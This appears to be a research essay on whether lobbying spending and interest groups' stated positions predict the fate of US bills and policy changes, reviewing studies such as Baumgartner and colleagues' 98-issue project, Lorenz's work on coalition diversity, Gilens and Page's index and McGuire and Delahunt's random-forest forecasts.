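AI bills alone can't provide this test, because only 14 of the 558 became law. Suppose half of the bills had attracted heavy lobbying, and nine of the 14 laws came from that half. The heavily lobbied bills would have passed at almost twice the rate of the others. Yet if lobbying had no connection with passage, a split at least that favorable to the lobbied bills would still happen about one time in five. A model would have to learn from bills on all subjects, with AI bills used to check whether the same relationship seems to hold.

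The cleanest test of current language models would use bills whose outcomes are still unknown, so the model could not have read the answers. Researchers could ask a model for two forecasts of each bill in the Congress that opens in January 2027, one with the latest lobbying reports and one without, and publish both before the bill's outcome is known. The full results would come only in January 2029, when that Congress ends.

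## Does the better-funded side usually win in Washington?

Nobody has tested lobbying data in a forecast, so the best evidence comes from research on whether the better-funded side gets what it wants. In the most thorough study, the better-funded side succeeded about half the time. The side defending existing policy succeeded much more often.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen federal issues for four years. Random selection matters because lobbying is concentrated on a few famous fights. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) examined 137 randomly chosen issues and found that the busiest 5 percent accounted for more than 45 percent of the lobbying, while the quieter half accounted for less than 3 percent. A researcher who looks only at well-known fights, or only at bills that reach a vote, misses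 most of the issues lobbyists work on.

### How the researchers chose the issues

No list exists of everything lobbyists are working on, so the researchers built their sample from lobbying disclosures. They took 19,692 reports from 1996, filed by 5,907 organisations, and counted the issues each organisation mentioned. Then they drew organisations at random, with each one's chance of selection proportional to the number of issues it mentioned.

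Next, they interviewed an in-house lobbyist at each organisation and asked about the latest federal issue to have crossed their desk. When lobbyists wanted to discuss something more interesting, the researchers steered them back. An organisation with 100 issues was more likely to enter the sample, but each of its issues had only about a one in 100 chance of being the latest, so the two effects offset each other. An issue's chance of selection therefore depended on how many organisations were working on it, not on how many other issues those organisations had.

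Of the 173 lobbyists approached, 98 took part in interviews between 1999 and 2002, and each supplied one issue. The issues included normal trade relations with China, a ban on selling bear organs, and Medicare's pay rates for clinical social workers in nursing homes. About a fifth concerned health. Twelve had no newspaper coverage, and only 51 reached a floor vote in either chamber.

### Sides, resources and success

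The researchers asked each lobbyist who else was involved, then interviewed people on the other sides. They interviewed 315 people in all and used those interviews and public documents to identify 2,221 prominent advocates, about 40 percent of whom were government officials. They grouped the advocates into 214 sides, putting everyone who wanted the same outcome on the same side, even if they never spoke to each other. Most issues had two sides, one seeking a particular change and one defending the status quo.

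The researchers recorded each organisation's lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership, financial assets and number of lobbyists who had recently been government officials. They also counted each side's allies in government. "Mid-level" allies were committee and subcommittee leaders and senior appointees in federal departments. "High-level" allies were party leaders in Congress and the White House.

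The researchers scored advocates on whether they got all, some or none of what they wanted. Advocates who opposed a change got the highest score if nothing happened. A second measure gave more weight to ambitious goals by adding up results on six kinds of change, such as changes to the federal budget or to private companies' costs. The researchers calculated both measures at the end of the Congress in which they did the interviews and again two years later.

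Lobbying disclosures don't divide spending by issue, so the researchers had to use each organisation's total. A drug company's whole lobbying budget counted toward an issue even if only one of its lobbyists worked on it. Such errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so money spent on an issue may matter more than the results suggest. But a forecaster using the same disclosures has the same problem, which makes the weaker correlation the relevant one for forecasting.

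### How often policy changed

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues after two years and on six in ten after four. This is the study's main evidence of status quo bias, the tendency of existing policy to survive attempts to change it. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying had begun before the first two-year period and continued after it.

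The chance of change on an issue, 41 percent, is much higher than the 2 percent chance that a new bill becomes law because an issue is much broader than a bill. Members of Congress introduced an average of nine bills on each issue. If each bill had a 3.6 percent chance of becoming law, the rate in Nay's data, and the outcomes were independent, at least one would become law about 28 percent of the time. Policy could also change without a law. After Congress dropped a provision that would have let manufacturers make generic AIDS drugs for Africa, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

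The researchers trace much of the bias to a lack of attention. Over 40 percent of the sides struggled to interest anyone in their issue, before any opponent had to act. Defenders of existing policy can also win by raising doubts about what a change would cost or whether it would work. The members of Congress who control the agenda often helped write the policy that others want to replace.

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an early version of the book's chapter on money, describes a campaign that failed despite having money, well-connected lobbyists, nearly 100 supporting groups and no organised opposition. Phone companies wanted to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills that dated from 1898, when it helped pay for the Spanish-American War. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with only two votes against, but it stalled in the Senate, where leaders had other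 priorities. Supporters then tried to attach it to a spending bill, which the President vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, and there was no longer a chance of a tax cut.

### Did richer groups win more often?

The researchers first calculated correlations between individual groups' resources and their success. A correlation of 1 would mean that success rose exactly in line with resources, and 0 would mean no relationship. On the first measure of success, the correlations ran from −.09 to +.08 in the 2007 draft and from −.04 to +.06 in the book's manuscript. None of the correlations on the manuscript's other measures exceeded .08. For lobbying spending alone, the correlations were between −.02 and +.01.

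A correlation of .08 is very small. If half of the groups were rich and half of all groups won, 54 percent of the rich groups and 46 percent of the poor ones would have won. The slight advantages that appeared went to businesses with large assets and groups that employed former officials.

Each side's combined resources were only weakly related to its success. The correlation with success was between .03 and .10 for total lobbying spending and between −.04 and .09 for campaign contributions. With 191 sides, none of these correlations can be distinguished from zero. Having mid-level allies in government was more strongly correlated with success, at .10 to .18. In their synopsis of the book, Baumgartner and colleagues estimate that resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

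The simplest test compared the sides within each issue and asked whether the one with more of a resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level government allies | 56% | 55 |
| Former officials lobbying | 55% | 40 |
| Financial resources of associations | 55% | 64 |
| Members | 53% | 64 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 64 |
| Financial resources of businesses | 48% | 37 |
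| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| High-level government allies | 45% | 31 |

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent. In their data, the richer side won 52 percent of the time across 64 issues, which is compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 63 percent. That clearly rules out 80 percent but not 60, so the richer side could have a modest advantage that the study was too small to detect.

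The comparison also left out about a third of the issues. According to Leech and colleagues, 17 had no active conflict, eight ended the same way for every side, and another eight had only government officials on one of the two sides. The table therefore covers only contested issues, and money might work differently where nobody objects.

### Separating defenders from challengers

The correlations mix sides that wanted change with sides that wanted to prevent it. The researchers therefore built separate statistical models for the two, using an index of resources that averages ten standardised measures. They subtracted the opponents' combined score from each side's own score to get its resource advantage. The models take the form

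ln[P(success ≥ k) / P(success < k)] = aₖ + b₁ × resource advantage + b₂ × mid-level allies + …

where k is partial or full success. A positive b means that the factor goes with better results when the others are held constant. The table gives the estimates of b, with standard errors in brackets.

| Factor | Defenders, two years | Defenders, four years | Challengers, two years | Challengers, four years |
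|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource advantage | 1.24 (0.50) | 0.64 (0.39) | 0.72 (0.31) | 0.06 (0.22) |
| Mid-level allies | 0.34 (0.20) | 0.29 (0.16) | 0.003 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Sides in the model | 63 | 63 | 107 | 107 |

Here money and the other resources do seem to matter, at least for the first two years. The researchers compared sides at the 20th and 80th percentiles of resource advantage. Between those two levels, defenders' chance of keeping the status quo rose from 76 to 94 percent, and challengers' chance of getting at least a modest change rose from 17 to 32 percent.

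Baumgartner and colleagues call the effect for defenders "somewhat modest", since defenders usually win anyway. But in the same data, defenders' chance of losing ground fell from 24 to 6 percent, a large difference to someone forecasting change. After four years, the defenders' advantage was weaker and less certain, and the challengers' advantage had disappeared.

It mattered more which side a group was on. When the administration was not working against them, a typical defending side had an 88 percent chance of success after two years and a typical challenger 24 percent. (The administration's own position also mattered more than resources in these models.)

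Mid-level allies helped defenders slightly and made no clear difference to challengers. In *Partners in Advocacy*, Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) treat the ability to recruit serving officials as one of the main signs of power in Washington. Such an ally can offset money, as in the fight between banks and credit unions. The banks had far more money and lobbyists, and they wanted to limit whom credit unions could accept as members. But the credit unions had a friendly public image and the support of their federal regulator, and they often won.

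High-level allies did not guarantee success, because the other side often had them too. In the fight over normal trade relations with China, opponents had the help of the House Democrats' vote-counting operation. The supporters, who won, had the White House, three former presidents and the Republicans in both chambers.

These models are weaker evidence for a forecaster than they may seem. The researchers never tested them on issues beyond the ones used to fit them. The defenders' model estimates the effects of six factors from only 63 sides, most of which succeeded. Six of the ten measures in the resource index come from lobbying and campaign finance disclosures, but a forecaster would still have to work out which organisations are on which side, which the researchers did through interviews.

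### Why the money cancels out

Rich and poor groups often lobby for the same thing. The correlation between a group's lobbying spending and that of its allies was only .17, and across the 13 resources the researchers compared, it ranged from .05 to .31. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fight over drug prices, lobbied together for federal money to buy drugs for patients without adequate insurance. Each company put in $5,000 and each activist group $500. The coalition got additional funding, so the companies and activists all count as winners. Because everyone on a side gets the same result, differences in wealth between allies can't explain who wins.

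Opponents also respond to each other. The correlation between the two camps' resources was .44 on issues where policy did not change and .40 on issues where it did. A group has little reason to spend heavily against a proposal that has little chance of passing, but once the proposal looks likely to succeed, its opponents call in their own allies. Because each side's money offsets the other's, spending could matter to both sides and still be of little use to an outsider trying to predict the result.

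Comparing one prominent group from each side can exaggerate the imbalance in resources. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association and one of the richest lobbying groups in the country, opposed the generic AIDS drugs plan. ACT UP, which supported it, had no lobbyists and, according to its website, no paid staff. But PhRMA had few allied organisations and ACT UP had many, so the drug industry's side was richer by much less than a comparison of the two groups suggests.

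The researchers found only 19 issues on which one side had far more resources than the other. They write that the wealthier side tends to win in such cases, but their counts support this only when that side is defending existing policy.

| Balance of resources | Issues | Policy changed within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers far ahead | 12 | 5 (42%) |
| Roughly even | 61 | 26 (43%) |
| Defenders far ahead | 7 | 1 (14%) |

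The table covers the 80 issues with organised interests on more than one side. Challengers with a large advantage did no better than challengers with no advantage. Defenders with a large advantage kept the status quo on six issues out of seven, but that could be luck. If their true risk of change were 43 percent, as on the evenly matched issues, they would still keep the status quo on at least six of seven issues about one time in eight.

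The researchers' third explanation is that existing policy already reflects past power. They give the example of student loans, where banks collected fees while the government guaranteed repayment. The banks had won that arrangement earlier, so there was no particular reason to expect Congress to give them even more when it returned to the subject. If this explanation is right, policy should change when the balance of power changes, and a group's usual level of spending should do little to predict such changes. The idea is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly because it measured groups' resources, not how those resources had changed.

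This explanation may fit AI less well. Every issue in the sample involved an existing policy, often one that groups had fought over for decades. Congress has passed few laws on AI, so earlier lobbying has done less to shape the status quo. A company that wants few federal rules still benefits from status quo bias, while one that wants Congress to override state laws has to overcome it.

### Is 40 percent a low rate of change?

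In *Lobbying Yields Nothing?*, an article for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, Drutman (2010) objected to news coverage of the book. He called a 40 percent success rate astonishing given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington, and suggested that it might have passed 50 percent if the study had run longer.

That guess seems reasonable. Policy changed on 30 of the 98 issues in the first two years (31 percent) and on ten of the remaining 68 in the next two (15 percent). If policy had changed on another 15 percent of the remaining issues in the following two years, the total would have reached about half of the original 98. The falling rate is also useful to a forecaster, because an issue that had gone two years without change was only about half as likely to change in the next two.

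It is hard to tell whether 40 percent shows a strong bias, because there is no obvious figure to expect without one. The way the researchers chose the issues could also have skewed the result in either direction. Lobbyists tend to avoid hopeless causes, so proposals in general probably fail more often than those in the sample. But on any given day, a lobbyist is more likely to be working on an issue that drags on for years than on one that Congress settles in a month, so the sample may contain too many stalemates.

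But that percentage isn't the only evidence of status quo bias. Defenders of the status quo did much better than challengers in the models, and challengers, like the phone companies, often failed even without organised opposition.

### What the sample leaves out

The study could include an issue only if a lobbyist was working on it. Baumgartner and colleagues compared their sample with a Gallup poll on the country's most important problem. The public put crime and the economy first, while lobbyists worked mostly on health, the environment, transport and banking. The researchers found no campaigns to raise the minimum wage or expand unemployment benefits. The organisations that supplied the issues were also richer than the others working on them. Money may therefore have its largest effect before a fight begins, by influencing which issues anyone works on.

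Business also did better when nobody opposed it. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the same 98 issues. According to a summary that members of the team wrote for Good Authority, a political science site, businesses and citizen groups succeeded equally often when they faced opposition. When nobody opposed them, businesses often got what they wanted, such as money for Army helicopters, while citizen groups were more often ignored. A campaign to reform criminal justice, for example, made no progress even though it had no organised opponents.

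This limits the finding that the richer side wins half the time, because that comparison left out issues without conflict. A small provision that one company wants and nobody opposes might have a better chance than a major bill on which the company spends far more. The difference may have little to do with money, since the small provision could also be easier to grant. A request for helicopters that the Army already uses is simpler than a request for a new approach to criminal justice.

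Business's success against opposition also depended on who the opponents were. Business won nine of 11 fights with labor unions, but only nine of 16 against coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations. The samples are small, and the unions' poor record is hard to explain by money alone. On average, the unions in the study gave more than four times as much in campaign contributions as the businesses did, though they spent less than half as much on lobbying.

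A review for the Cato Institute notes that the sample centres on Congress. Groups may have more influence over federal agencies, where they may face fewer opponents. The researchers say they probably undercounted issues that only agencies or courts handled. This is less of a problem for forecasting bills, but it matters if a company that loses in Congress can get a similar result from a regulator.

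### Do the results still hold?

The interviews are more than 20 years old and predate super PACs, which appeared in 2010. Total spending on lobbying has also grown. Baumgartner and colleagues put it at about $2 billion a year, while Drutman put it at $3.5 billion in 2010. Higher spending on both sides might change little, since the money could still cancel out. If one side's spending grew much faster, more fights would be lopsided, and the study includes too few of those to show how they usually end.

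The original team has returned to the 98 issues. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues ask whether the original winners are still winners and whether business has gained an advantage over citizen groups. Their conference abstract gives no results, and they do not appear to have published any.

Other research doesn't settle the question. In *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail*, Burstein (2020) notes that researchers who expect advocacy to affect policy are disappointed more often than not, which fits the 98-issue study. But Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the 98-issue study with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined the positions of leading interest groups and reached a different conclusion about their influence.

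### "Change is rare" and "money is useless"

A forecaster who starts with a 2 percent chance for a new federal bill has already allowed for status quo bias, because that rate includes all the bills that died from lack of attention. Lowering the forecast again because the status quo usually wins would count the bias twice. The bias is more useful for questions that have no good base rate, such as whether federal policy on some AI issue will change at all by the end of the next Congress. The 31 percent rate from the first two years is a rough starting point for an issue that lobbyists are actively working on.

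The study doesn't show that money is useless. Over 80 percent of the sides had at least one organisation with its own lobbyist, which left few moneyless sides to compare with the rest. Drutman suggests that taking part at all requires a lot of money. If so, a side that can't afford it may lose without appearing in a study of this kind.

Challengers were far ahead in funding on five of the 32 issues where policy changed and on seven of the 48 where it did not. The likelihood ratio is (5/32) / (7/48), or about 1.1, so a large lead for challengers should barely change a forecaster's odds of policy change. Defenders were far ahead on one of the 32 and six of the 48, a ratio of 0.25.

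Suppose a bill that has passed committee has a 25 percent chance of becoming law. Learning that its supporters have far more resources than its opponents would raise the forecast to about 26 percent. Learning that its opponents have far more would lower it to about 8 percent. For a new bill with a 2 percent chance, learning that its opponents have far more would lower the forecast to 0.5 percent, which would barely affect the forecaster's score.

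The ratio for defenders is very uncertain. If policy had changed on just one more of their seven issues, the forecast for the bill past committee would fall only to about 16 percent. The direction of the effect is still believable, because it is the same in the statistical model for defenders. Heavy spending against a bill probably predicts its fate better than heavy spending for it, but to use that, a forecaster has to find out who opposes the bill, which federal lobbying disclosures don't show.

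## Do the positions groups take on a proposal predict its fate?

The positions groups take on a proposal help predict its fate, at least modestly. Researchers have tested this with records of who supported and opposed each proposal, information that federal lobbying reports omit. They found that organised opposition and the variety of groups in favour predict the outcome better than the amount of money on either side.

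### Three states with positions on record

Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require organised groups to report the bills they lobby on and the side they take. Butler and Miller (2022) used those reports in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* and found that lobbying predicts what a legislature does with a bill, especially when the lobbying is against the bill.

Butler and Miller tested whether lobbyists affect a bill by winning over the legislators who vote on it or by influencing whether it comes up at all. Lobbying did not win votes on the committees that handled the bills, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda.

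A study that looked only at votes could miss the effect of opposition on which bills get a vote. Suppose 40 of 100 bills face strong opposition, and committee chairs schedule votes on four of those (10 percent) and on 30 of the other 60 (50 percent). If committees then approve nine in ten of both kinds, opposition will seem to make no difference, even though the strongly opposed bills were one-fifth as likely to get a vote.

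Experiments also give little sign that lobbyists change legislators' minds. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists on four field experiments in two state legislatures and found no effect. These results don't rule out influence, because one lobbyist's efforts are much weaker than a coalition's campaign. But they fit the finding that the useful information in groups' positions concerns scheduling. Positions should therefore help forecasters most while a bill is waiting in committee.

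*CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024) collects nearly 13 million positions from 17 states, including Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Colorado's register has an average of 133 positions per bill, Nebraska's 24 and Wisconsin's seven. But 57 percent of Colorado's positions are neutral, compared with 26 percent in each of the other two states, so a long list of names in Colorado may mostly show that groups are monitoring the bill. In all three states, opposing positions outnumber supporting ones by about two to one, so a single opponent is unremarkable and the balance between the sides should be more useful for predicting a bill's fate.

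Butler and Miller's results are only a rough guide to Congress, which passes a much smaller share of its bills. The evidence is also observational, so opposition may predict failure without causing it. For example, groups may oppose a bill more readily when they already know that the chair dislikes it. A forecaster could still use that opposition if it were reported in time. But states typically require groups to report positions monthly or twice a year, according to Hall and colleagues, so a position can appear after the legislature has dealt with the bill.

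### Why opposition may matter more than support

Studies of Congress support the same conclusion. In *Informational Lobbying* (2020), Matt Lerner reviewed research on federal lobbying and was 70 percent confident that a dollar spent against a proposal has more effect than a dollar spent for it. He cites work by the political scientist Amy McKay, a study by Ludema, Mayda and Mishra of about 1,400 bills from 1999 to 2006 to suspend tariffs on particular imports, and a study by Caldeira and Wright of Senate votes on three Supreme Court nominees.

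Caldeira and Wright estimated that Robert Bork would have faced two fewer opposing votes if the lobbying against him had been 10 percent smaller. For Clarence Thomas, they estimated that a 25 percent cut in opposition lobbying would have brought 33 more votes in favour, changing the Senate's 52 to 48 confirmation vote to 85 to 15. An effect that large is hard to believe, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Nominations also differ from bills because the Senate usually has to act on a nomination but can ignore a bill.

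The legislative process gives opponents an advantage. If a bill has to clear five stages and has an 80 percent chance at each, its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Supporters who guarantee that it clears one stage raise that to 41 percent, while opponents who halve its chance at one stage lower it to 16 percent. Opponents need to block the bill at only one stage, and they can choose the one where they have the best connections.

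However, opponents' win rates exaggerate this advantage because most bills fail whether or not anyone opposes them. Comparing opposed bills with otherwise similar unopposed bills is more useful.

Lerner also found almost no published studies in which lobbying had no effect, which suggests that researchers or journals may have left such results unpublished. Lerner advises against taking any numerical estimate of lobbying's effectiveness from this literature. That seems right for the size of the effect. The finding that opposition carries more weight than support is more believable, since it appears in state legislatures, Senate votes and tariff bills.

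### Diverse coalitions in Congress

*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017), the largest study of positions on federal bills, examines which bills get past committee, the first obstacle. It uses positions collected by MapLight, a nonprofit whose researchers searched news stories, blogs, websites and letters to members of Congress. They found 67,827 positions, taken by about 13,000 organisations on more than 5,390 bills. Lorenz excluded spending bills and renewals of existing programmes, which left 4,757 bills from 2005 to 2014.

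In the study, a bill counts as considered if a committee held a markup on it or sent it to the full chamber. For each bill, Lorenz subtracted the opponents' total from the supporters' on three measures: the number of organisations, the campaign money that PACs from their industries or causes gave in that election cycle, and "interest diversity", which is the number of different industries and causes on a side. For example, three drug companies have a diversity of one, while a doctors' association, a health insurer and a consumer group have a diversity of three.

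Lorenz expected a coalition's diversity to matter because a committee chair has limited time and prefers bills that can pass. Each industry or cause has ties to a different set of legislators, so a varied coalition suggests that a bill could attract votes well beyond the committee. The next table converts the coefficients of Lorenz's main model into changes in the odds of committee consideration. The first three rows compare bills one standard deviation below the average with bills one standard deviation above it.

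| Difference between two bills | Odds of consideration multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 18 more industries and causes in favour, net | 1.8 |
| 43 more organisations in favour, net | 0.5 |
| $77 million more in PAC money from supporting interests, net | 1.2 (not clearly different from 1) |
| Sponsor is in the majority and on the committee, rather than neither | 12 |

In the second row, larger coalitions had worse odds because the model holds diversity constant, so the extra organisations come from industries already represented. On a bill whose supporters outnumber its opponents, one more supporter from an industry already represented lowers the odds by about 1 percent, while one from a new industry raises them by about 2 percent.

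Having 18 more industries in its coalition raised an otherwise average bill's chance of consideration by 9.3 percentage points, but the sponsor's position in the legislature matters far more. Lorenz concludes that a diverse coalition can't make up for a sponsor outside the majority and is more likely to influence which of the majority's bills the committee takes up.

The effect on the chance of enactment is smaller in percentage points. If a bill has a 20 percent chance of committee consideration, and a quarter of bills that get past that stage become law, its chance of enactment is 5 percent. Multiplying the odds of consideration by 1.8 raises the chance of consideration to 31 percent and the chance of enactment to about 8 percent. This assumes that the coalition makes no difference after the committee stage, which the study didn't test.

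In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz compares two Republican bills from 2017, the failed attempt to replace the Affordable Care Act and the successful tax cuts. The health bill's opponents represented a much wider range of interests than its supporters. The tax bill had more opponents than supporters, but its supporters represented a wider range of interests. Someone who only counted organisations would have expected both bills to fail. Two well-known bills are weak evidence, though, and tax cuts may just have been easier for Republicans to agree on.

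### Problems with the congressional data

MapLight chose bills that had moved forward or appeared in the news, so the sample isn't typical. Committees sent 21 percent of the sampled bills to the full chamber, compared with 7 percent of all bills in those years. Lorenz argues that this selection probably makes the effects look smaller than they are. But the model's probabilities are too high for an ordinary bill with no press coverage.

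Timing is a more serious problem for forecasting. Organisations may announce their positions after a committee schedules a bill, and the study doesn't limit the data to earlier statements. Lorenz controls for the number of groups lobbying on each bill and argues that a bill's progress is unlikely to systematically attract new kinds of supporters. That is plausible, but a forecaster would want the test repeated using only positions public before the markup.

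The results for opponents suggest that timing does matter. When supporters outnumber opponents, the coefficients imply that one more opponent raises the odds of consideration by about 2 percent if it comes from a new industry and about 6 percent if it doesn't. This is probably because opponents speak up when a bill starts to move, which makes their appearance a sign of progress. The opposition itself is unlikely to help the bill.

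Differences between the datasets may explain why this seems to contradict the results from the three states. The states require groups to declare positions on any bill they lobby, including bills that never advance. MapLight's researchers looked for public statements about bills that were already attracting attention. Early opposition to an obscure bill may therefore suggest that it is less likely to pass, while a burst of new opposition may suggest that the bill now has a serious chance.

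The link between diversity and consideration also seems to depend on party control. It was clear when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, or the two chambers. For the 789 bills from periods when one party controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, the estimate was slightly negative and very uncertain. Republicans control all three in the 2025–2026 Congress, so Lorenz's main finding may not apply to it.

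Diversity does seem to help coalitions in at least one other part of government. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with different kinds of organisations. They did not favour coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. Agency officials don't need a majority of legislators, so diversity may have some value beyond showing that a bill can win votes.

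### Gilens and Page's index

Like the study of 98 lobbying issues, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) followed policies over several years. It analysed 1,779 proposed policy changes drawn from national survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002, and counted a proposal as adopted if the change took place within four years of the survey. The data include the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, on a scale from strongly opposed to strongly in favour.

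McGuire and Delahunt (2020), in *Predicting United States policy outcomes with Random Forests*, give the formula that combines those positions into one index:

index = log(F₂ + ½F₁ + 1) − log(O₂ + ½O₁ + 1)

F₂ is the number of groups strongly in favour and F₁ the number somewhat in favour. O₂ and O₁ are the same counts for opponents. The logarithm gives each additional group on a side less weight than the one before. With natural logarithms, one strong supporter and no opponents (log 2 − log 1) gives the same score, 0.69, as eleven strong supporters and five strong opponents (log 12 − log 6). The index does not account for money, and it weights support and opposition equally.

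Gilens and Page compared the index with the preferences of people in the middle of the income distribution, who represented average citizens, and people at the 90th percentile, who represented "economic elites". Bashir's (2015) review of the study reprints the coefficients.

| Predictor of policy change | On its own | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| What average citizens want | 0.64 | 0.03 |
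| What people at the 90th percentile want | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest-group index | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each predictor was related to policy change on its own, but when the model included all three, the coefficient for average citizens fell almost to zero. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens have little or none. Journalists went further and called the United States an oligarchy.

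### The dispute over average citizens

Bashir objects that the data can't cleanly separate the influence of the two income groups, because they usually want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94 in the surveys and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for shared survey error. When two predictors are this similar, a statistical model can easily attribute their shared effect to only one of them.

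To test this, Bashir generated artificial data with the same correlations and known coefficients, then ran a similar regression. When the true coefficient for average citizens was about 0.4, the estimate was still close to zero in more than 20 percent of trials. Even with a true coefficient of 0.56, as high as the one for interest groups, this happened in more than 10 percent of trials. The original result is therefore weak evidence that average citizens have no influence, though this doesn't show that they have as much as the rich.

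The dispute over which income group politicians respond to matters less for forecasting than for democracy. Bashir found that the model predicts almost the same number of policy changes when the coefficients for the two groups are swapped. A forecaster who knows what either group wants therefore has most of the available information.

The objection does little to weaken the interest-group index either. Gilens and Page, quoted by Econlib (2014), report a correlation of only .04 between the index and average citizens' preferences, so the groups' positions contain information that public opinion doesn't. The index's coefficient also hardly changed when the model included all three predictors.

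The whole model still explains little of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.074). Policy changed in 588 of the 1,779 cases, or 33 percent. Predicting 33 percent every time would give a Brier score of 0.221, and an R² of 0.074 corresponds to improving that score to about 0.205 on the same data. A forecaster would probably see a smaller improvement, because the model corrects for measurement error and was fitted to the cases it explains. Existing policy also tends to persist. Even when at least 80 percent of high-income people favoured a change, it happened only 52 percent of the time.

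### Which groups, rather than how many

McGuire and Delahunt came closer to a real forecasting test. They used random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. In one version, they trained the models on cases before 1997 and then used them to predict the 649 cases from 1997 onwards. All the models used the preferences of high-income people.

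| What else the model used | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The interest-group index | 65% | 0.70 |
| The 43 groups separately, and six broad policy domains | 69% | 0.76 |
| The 43 groups separately, and 19 narrower policy areas | 71% | 0.77 |

McGuire and Delahunt attribute most of the gain over the index to using individual groups' positions. The index treats every group alike, but some groups' positions are much more informative than others. When defence contractors strongly favoured a change in foreign policy, it almost always happened, even if high-income people opposed it. When the contractors opposed a change, the outcome depended on high-income opinion. On social welfare, the most informative group was AARP, which represents older Americans.

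A group's positions can help predict a proposal's fate even if the group usually loses. On social welfare, the securities and investment association almost always got the opposite of what it wanted, so its support was a sign that a proposal would fail. This may reflect which proposals it chose to support more than its influence. It took a position in only about 15 cases per test set, so the pattern could easily disappear.

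The best model's forecasts were informative, but their accuracy was limited. If it was equally good at identifying adopted and rejected proposals, about half of the proposals it predicted would succeed would have done so, compared with 29 percent of all proposals in the test period. Some of its accuracy also came from information about each proposal's subject. In that period, 57 percent of foreign policy proposals succeeded, compared with 12 percent of social welfare proposals. Every model that McGuire and Delahunt report includes interest groups, so their results don't show how much the groups' positions add to a forecast that already uses subject and public opinion.

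The cases come from survey questions, which tend to cover policies the public has heard of. Two literature reviews that Lerner summarises found that lobbying succeeds more often on narrow issues with little public attention. The importance of particular groups may also have changed since 2002. A forecaster would need to relearn which groups' positions are informative on AI from the few AI laws that exist.

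### What does lobbying money do to a proposal's chances?

Kang (2015), in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, estimates that lobbying money has only a small effect on outcomes, even if positions help predict them. Kang tracked 538 energy policies in 445 pieces of legislation during the 2007–2008 Congress, along with the lobbying of major energy firms and trade associations. Kang counted each part of a bill that deals with a single issue as a separate policy, and so could follow a tax credit for solar energy from a failed energy bill into the law that bailed out the financial industry.

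Lobbying changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points. Over 538 policies, that adds up to about a quarter of one law. The effect was small partly because supporters' spending offset some of opponents' spending. But even a group that lobbied alone would have had to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance by 1.2 percentage points.

Spending that much can still be rational. If a policy is worth $600 million to a company, 1.2 percentage points are worth $7.2 million, more than twice the cost. Kang estimates average returns of 137 to 152 percent. The policies in the study were worth over $400 billion to major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying during the period. A large lobbying budget may therefore reflect high stakes and be a weak guide to the chance of success.

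These estimates depend on a game-theoretic model of how the groups choose their spending, and they cover one industry in one Congress. They also include only what happens after someone introduces a policy. Kang notes that lobbying might influence which policies Congress discusses in the first place, and the estimates would miss that effect.

Lobbying may matter more on a single large bill. Meng and Rode studied the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a 2009 climate bill that passed the House but never came to a vote in the Senate. They used lobbying records to compare firms that expected to gain from the bill with firms that expected to lose. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying by the expected losers was significantly more effective.

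Meng and Rode's result is another sign that dollars spent for and against a bill aren't interchangeable. It also suggests that when firms won't state their positions, we can estimate them from who would gain or lose. But the study covers only one bill, so it can't show how well lobbying predicts the fate of others. That bill was also exceptionally broad, with consequences for most of the economy, so its balance of winners and losers may have been unusual.

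### Why bills with group support pass more often

Group support can help predict whether a bill will pass even if lobbying has little effect. Bos (2025), in *Interest Group Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage*, cites two studies that link group support to passage. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig found that bills in Congress were more likely to pass when the "Dear Colleague" letters that members circulate to attract cosponsors included endorsements from groups. Kroeger found that California bills sponsored by interest groups became law more often than other bills.

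Endorsements might persuade legislators, or groups might write better bills. Bos offers a third explanation, that groups choose proposals they expect to win. In the model, a friendly group can offer a legislator a ready-made proposal. The legislator may accept it, spend resources writing one, or do nothing. The friendly group and an opposing group then choose how much effort to put in, and the one that puts in more wins. Neither group recovers its effort if it loses.

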